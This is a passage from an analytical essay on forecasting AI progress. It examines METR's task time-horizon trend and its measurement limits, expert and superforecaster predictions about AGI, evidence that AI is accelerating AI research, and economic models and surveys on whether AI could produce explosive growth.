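The panel also forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours, which means a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours requires another 1.2 doublings. If that takes until sometime in 2030, the horizon doubles only every 29 to 39 months. The experts' medians therefore imply progress at about the usual rate until the end of 2026, then at less than a quarter of that rate. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

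These medians come from separate questions, and perhaps no single expert believes both. The wording could also have contributed, since the question was about tasks requiring "8 hours or more" of expert effort, and a literal reader might include tasks that take a month. But if the experts do expect such a slowdown, a forecaster should ask them what will cause it.

One possible cause is a decision to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. A trend model has no data on such a slowdown, but an expert who follows the companies might anticipate one.

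### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures against the time each task takes people, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 80% success. This requires many tasks that the model sometimes fails. METR's January set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

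The resulting ranges are very wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still concluded that her forecasts from a month or two earlier had been much too conservative. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May.

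An 80% horizon of eight hours would be hard to measure reliably, even though it is well below 16 hours, because the same curve produces both the 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% horizon for Mythos was probably at least 16 hours, five times its 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of more than 40 hours. It would solve nearly everything in the May set, so its score would depend on a handful of failures, and one badly written task could shift the score noticeably.

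Changing the tasks also changes the scores. When METR moved to the larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used slightly different sets of models.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises almost steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 89-day doubling time starts in 2024, when the leading models' 50% horizons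 were still a few minutes, so some of that speed may come from progress through the easier 2-to-30-minute range. This is a good reason to prefer the slower doubling times when forecasting the step from three hours to eight.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed a lot. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

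A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months at the trend's pace. Measurement error of that size can therefore shift the date when the trend reaches eight hours by months, but it can't explain a gap of several years. If Mythos's true horizon was 3.1 hours, staying below eight hours until the end of 2028 would require a doubling time of 23 months, over three times the slowest in the table. If its true horizon was 2.3 times shorter, the doubling time would still have to be 12 months.

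Most of the panel's answers probably also predate the Mythos result. If the horizon grew from that result at the pace the superforecasters' medians imply, it would reach eight hours between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A forecaster who gives the trend most weight could reasonably put the chance of reaching eight hours by the end of 2028 at about 85%. The other 15% would cover a deliberate pause, a change in what METR measures, and whatever the experts know but have not explained.

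METR has already changed the test. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version of the test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so a model with an eight-hour horizon on the new set would not necessarily have had the same horizon on the old one. Anyone betting on the question should first settle which set counts.

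### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR gives three reasons why a model whose time horizon passes eight hours still could not automate every job. The human times come from people new to each task, and someone who knows the project would be much quicker. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and computer security. A program can also score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no clear-cut score.

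Even within software, an 80% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks with different chances of success. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks near its 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can safely hand over the tasks the model always solves if it knows in advance which ones they are.

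METR's November tests included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and mathematics.

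The cautious side's best evidence comes from inside the AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. Models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from a general index of AI capability put the benchmark horizon at almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. If those estimates are right, AI systems had already passed the panel's threshold when OpenAI's researchers could rely on them for only about a quarter of an hour's work.

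OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also contains evidence for the other side:

| Human time for the research task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. So at success rates of around one in four, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. This result comes from real work and doesn't depend on METR's curve. Naam found that growth at the 80% success level between June and October was much slower than forecast. Both findings can be correct, because a model can get much better at long tasks that it usually fails while still making occasional mistakes on short ones. OpenAI measured its own products, and success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring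 training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models.

Which of these figures a firm should plan around depends on how easily its staff can catch mistakes. A 46% success rate on three-hour tasks may save a lot of time if they can check each result quickly, but the 16-minute figure is more relevant if a mistake would go unnoticed.

### A median of 2050 for general AI

The panel expects AGI much later than it expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

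Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it would. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Someone who gave the experts' median answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is the 80% chance that the condition holds multiplied by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does. Their overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. Reports that "experts expect AGI in 2050" leave out the condition, and often the definition of AGI too.

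METR's trend cannot be extended to this definition, because no length of software task corresponds to outperforming good lawyers and accountants. The trend would reach tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours, or eight doublings beyond eight hours) between mid-2029 and late 2031. An expert could accept that date for software and still defend 2050 for every occupation, but only if she believed that progress would be much slower on work that can't be scored automatically, as METR's judgment tasks suggest it might be. In that case, her forecast should not change much if AI reaches eight-hour tasks early. If she would bring her date forward by ten years, she has been treating the benchmark as better evidence about AGI than her argument allows.

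Those who expect AGI much sooner argue that AI is starting to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests this claim with unusual access to one company. Since October 2025, an index of Anthropic's models' capabilities has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8; main figures reported in The Indian Express). METR attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

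In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if each gain in capability speeds up the next, a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The conclusion depends on the gains compounding. If AI doubled the pace of research only once, the trend would reach each milestone sooner but keep the same shape.

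Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's access is a good reason to take its conclusion seriously, but a forecaster should treat it as one informed opinion about one company and give it less weight than a published price series.

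### Growth that speeds itself up

Some forecasters think AI could change the growth rate of the world economy. Like the argument about solar panels, their argument starts from a long record. World output grew extremely slowly for most of history, faster after farming spread, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. If the growth rate has tended to rise with output, extending the record forward gives growth far faster than 3% a year.

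With Y for output, g for its yearly growth rate, and s and B for constants:

g = s · Y^B

If B is zero, output grows by a constant percentage, so it rises exponentially. If B is greater than zero, the economy's percentage growth rate rises as it gets larger. The usual explanation is that more output feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and ideas raise output.

Suppose B is one half and growth today is 3% a year. The first doubling of output takes about 19.5 years. The growth rate is then 1.41 times as high, so the second doubling takes 13.8 years, and the third takes 9.8. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. An endless series of such periods adds up to a finite total, here about 67 years. Within that time output would double infinitely often. In general:

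time until infinite output = 1 / (B × today's growth rate)

Real output can't be infinite, so the formula must fail before that date. People who use it take the date to mean that growth would speed up until it met some limit the formula leaves out.

Hanson, the economist who asked about inside and outside views, fitted a different curve in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He described history as a series of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a steady growth rate about a hundred times faster than the last. Output on his curve does not become infinite at any date. Based on the two past transitions between modes, the curve weakly suggests that a new mode could appear within a century, with output doubling in days or weeks.

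David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the self-accelerating formula and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His median date for infinite output was 2047, though he did not present it as a literal prediction. In a 2021 report for the same organisation, Tom Davidson asked whether advanced AI could produce *explosive growth*, which he defined as world output growing by at least 30% a year. At that rate the economy would double about every two years and eight months.

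### What the long-run fits rest on

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so economists estimate early output by multiplying a guess at the population by an assumed standard of living, usually close to subsistence. For most of the record, the curve therefore reflects guesses about population. Errors in those guesses could make a few sudden changes look like smooth acceleration, or the reverse. This matters because Hanson's curve and Roodman's lead to different predictions.

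The long-run trend fits worst in recent decades, for which the data are good. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% a year in the 2010s, even though the economy had become several times larger. With B at one half, the simple formula reaches infinite output 28 years after 2019 only if growth in 2019 was about 7%, more than twice the actual rate. An exponent fitted only to the years since 1960 would be negative.

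Believers in acceleration have a good explanation for the slowdown since the 1960s. Richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people, which broke the feedback loop. AI might restore it. If a computer can do a researcher's job, a growing economy can add researchers as fast as it can build computers. On this view, growth slowed because the economy couldn't increase its labour force at will, and a machine workforce would remove that limit. This causal claim makes the argument depend much more on what AI can do than on estimates of output in 5000 BCE.

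The other main objection concerns bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes half of all the work in the economy free, measured by its present cost, while the other half still needs the same people and nothing can replace them. Output can then at most double, which is 3.5% a year if spread over 20 years. If AI makes 90% of the work free, output can rise tenfold, or about 12% a year over the same period. The limit disappears only at 100%. In practice, people can often replace an expensive service with a cheap one, which loosens the limit, and they can move from automated jobs to the remaining ones.

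In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus argued that explosive growth depends on how easily information can substitute for ordinary inputs. He looked for signs of it in economic data and concluded that a singularity was not near. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth in 2023, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but still thought high confidence was unwarranted. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that a later version of Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

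So the historical curve deserves little weight as a trend forecast of the kind that works for solar modules. There is no set of similar economies on which to test it with hindcasts, its early data are partly assumptions, and growth has fallen short of it for sixty years. It does show that growth rates have changed enormously before, which is a reason not to assume they will stay at 2% or 3%.

### What economists expect

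Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about the American economy. They described three scenarios for how capable AI will be in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can do years of research in months or days, and can run robots that help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

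The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected growth of only about 2.5% a year, compared with government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Even assuming rapid progress, experts expected growth of around 4% by 2050, and economists alone expected 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, and experts attributed about half of that fall to AI.

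Growth of 4% is a large change for a rich country. Over 20 years it would leave the economy about a third bigger than growth of 2.5% would. But it is nowhere near 30%, and the United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War. (The long-run models describe the world economy, which normally grows about a percentage point faster than the American one, but that accounts for very little of the gap.)

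The economists gave reasons a forecaster can examine: slow adoption, an ageing population, political reactions, shortages of infrastructure and the history of other general-purpose technologies. That history is their best argument. Electricity, cars and computers all transformed daily life, yet American output per person kept growing at around 2% a year. An economist who expects AI to double that rate is already forecasting an effect that none of those inventions had.

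The best reply is that all those inventions still needed people to run them. Respondents were asked to imagine machines that could do most of what workers do at the same cost, which no past invention could. A base rate from technologies that assist workers may be of little use in forecasting the effects of one that replaces them. The average also hides a lot of doubt. Economists' ordinary forecasts are close together, but the range of outcomes they consider plausible is considerably wider under the rapid scenario.

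### Capability or economic effects

Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in October 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its capabilities will advance. Karger and colleagues, who single him out as the clearest advocate of this view, found evidence against it. They used a *variance decomposition*, which divides the spread in people's forecasts into parts with different causes. Disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would advance. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups.

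Published forecasts make Cunningham's view seem plausible. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming near-term systems and modest adoption. Aghion and Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3 points from estimates of the tasks that GPT-4 could do. Anton Korinek has modelled productivity growth above 18% a year in an economy that already has AGI. These economists assume AI systems with very different capabilities, so Acemoglu's estimate and Korinek's could both be correct for different years.

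The survey removes this difference by giving everyone the same three scenarios. Whatever disagreement remains within a scenario counts as disagreement about economic effects. An invented example shows how such a split works, and how it can mislead:

| | Economist | AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 15% | 30% |
| Extra growth if it happens, in points a year | 1 | 5 |
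| Expected extra growth | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Their forecasts differ by 1.35 points. Two thirds of that gap, 0.9 points, comes from disagreement about the effect of rapid progress, holding its chance at their average of 22.5%. The remaining 0.45 points comes from disagreement about the chance of rapid progress, holding its effect at their average of 3 points.

Now suppose both believe that AI at the level described for 2030 would add 1 point to growth, and that AI able to replace people in every task would add 9. The specialist thinks rapid progress by 2030 has an even chance of leading to such AI in time to shape the economy of 2050, while the economist thinks it will not. The specialist's average effect is then 5 points and the economist's is 1, as in the table. The decomposition would still attribute two thirds of their disagreement to economic effects, even though they agree about economics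 and disagree only about capability after 2030.

The scenarios stop in 2030 and the forecasts run to 2050, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about twenty years of AI progress. Differences in those assumptions probably explain some of what the survey counts as disagreement about effects, but are unlikely to explain all of it. The rapid scenario describes machines that outperform people at most tasks for the same cost, and respondents who picture the same machines can still disagree about how much permits, power stations, customers' trust and the remaining human jobs will hold back growth. In the bottleneck arithmetic, growth is 12% if AI can't do 10% of work and 3.5% if it can't do 50%, and people could disagree about that share because they expect different things from robots or from regulators.

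### Which observations would be decisive

If Cunningham is right, measurements of AI should bring the two sides together. The most useful would be success rates on real work and on tasks that need judgment, since everyone already expects further gains on problems a computer can check. Naam now finds an 80% horizon of minutes inside an AI company. If that rose to several hours, people with low expectations of AI would find it hard to dismiss. If the horizon on real work is still under an hour in 2028, believers in rapid progress should lower their forecasts.

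If the survey's diagnosis is right, the same measurements might not narrow the dispute and could even widen it. Economists' forecasts differ more under the rapid scenario than they do overall, so news that the scenario had arrived would increase their disagreement. The decisive evidence would then be whether output rises in proportion in places where AI already does much of the work.

Anthropic is an early and imperfect example. According to The Indian Express, staff who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Meanwhile, the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The two numbers would be consistent if AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, as believers in bottlenecks predict. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is for a newer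 model than the ones used for most of the year's progress. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

Extreme effects of AI would show up in national growth figures much sooner than moderate ones. Suppose yearly growth varies by about 2 percentage points around its average for reasons unrelated to AI. By the method used earlier for the invented product's price, it would typically take about eight years of data after AI starts to affect growth to distinguish an average of 4% from 2.5% at odds of ten to one. Distinguishing 30% from 4% would take one year. Two years of ordinary growth therefore can't show that the economists are right about 4%, but ordinary growth long after AI had met the rapid scenario's description would be strong evidence against explosive growth.

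The next survey could test the two diagnoses by describing AI capabilities in 2040 and 2050 as well as in 2030, and asking for growth forecasts under each description. This is the quickest test, and it needs no new data about AI or the economy. If the economists' and specialists' forecasts move much closer together, the two groups were mostly disagreeing about AI. If the forecasts stay just as far apart, the two groups would do better to stop arguing about benchmarks and compare their estimates of how much of the economy's work would still need people.
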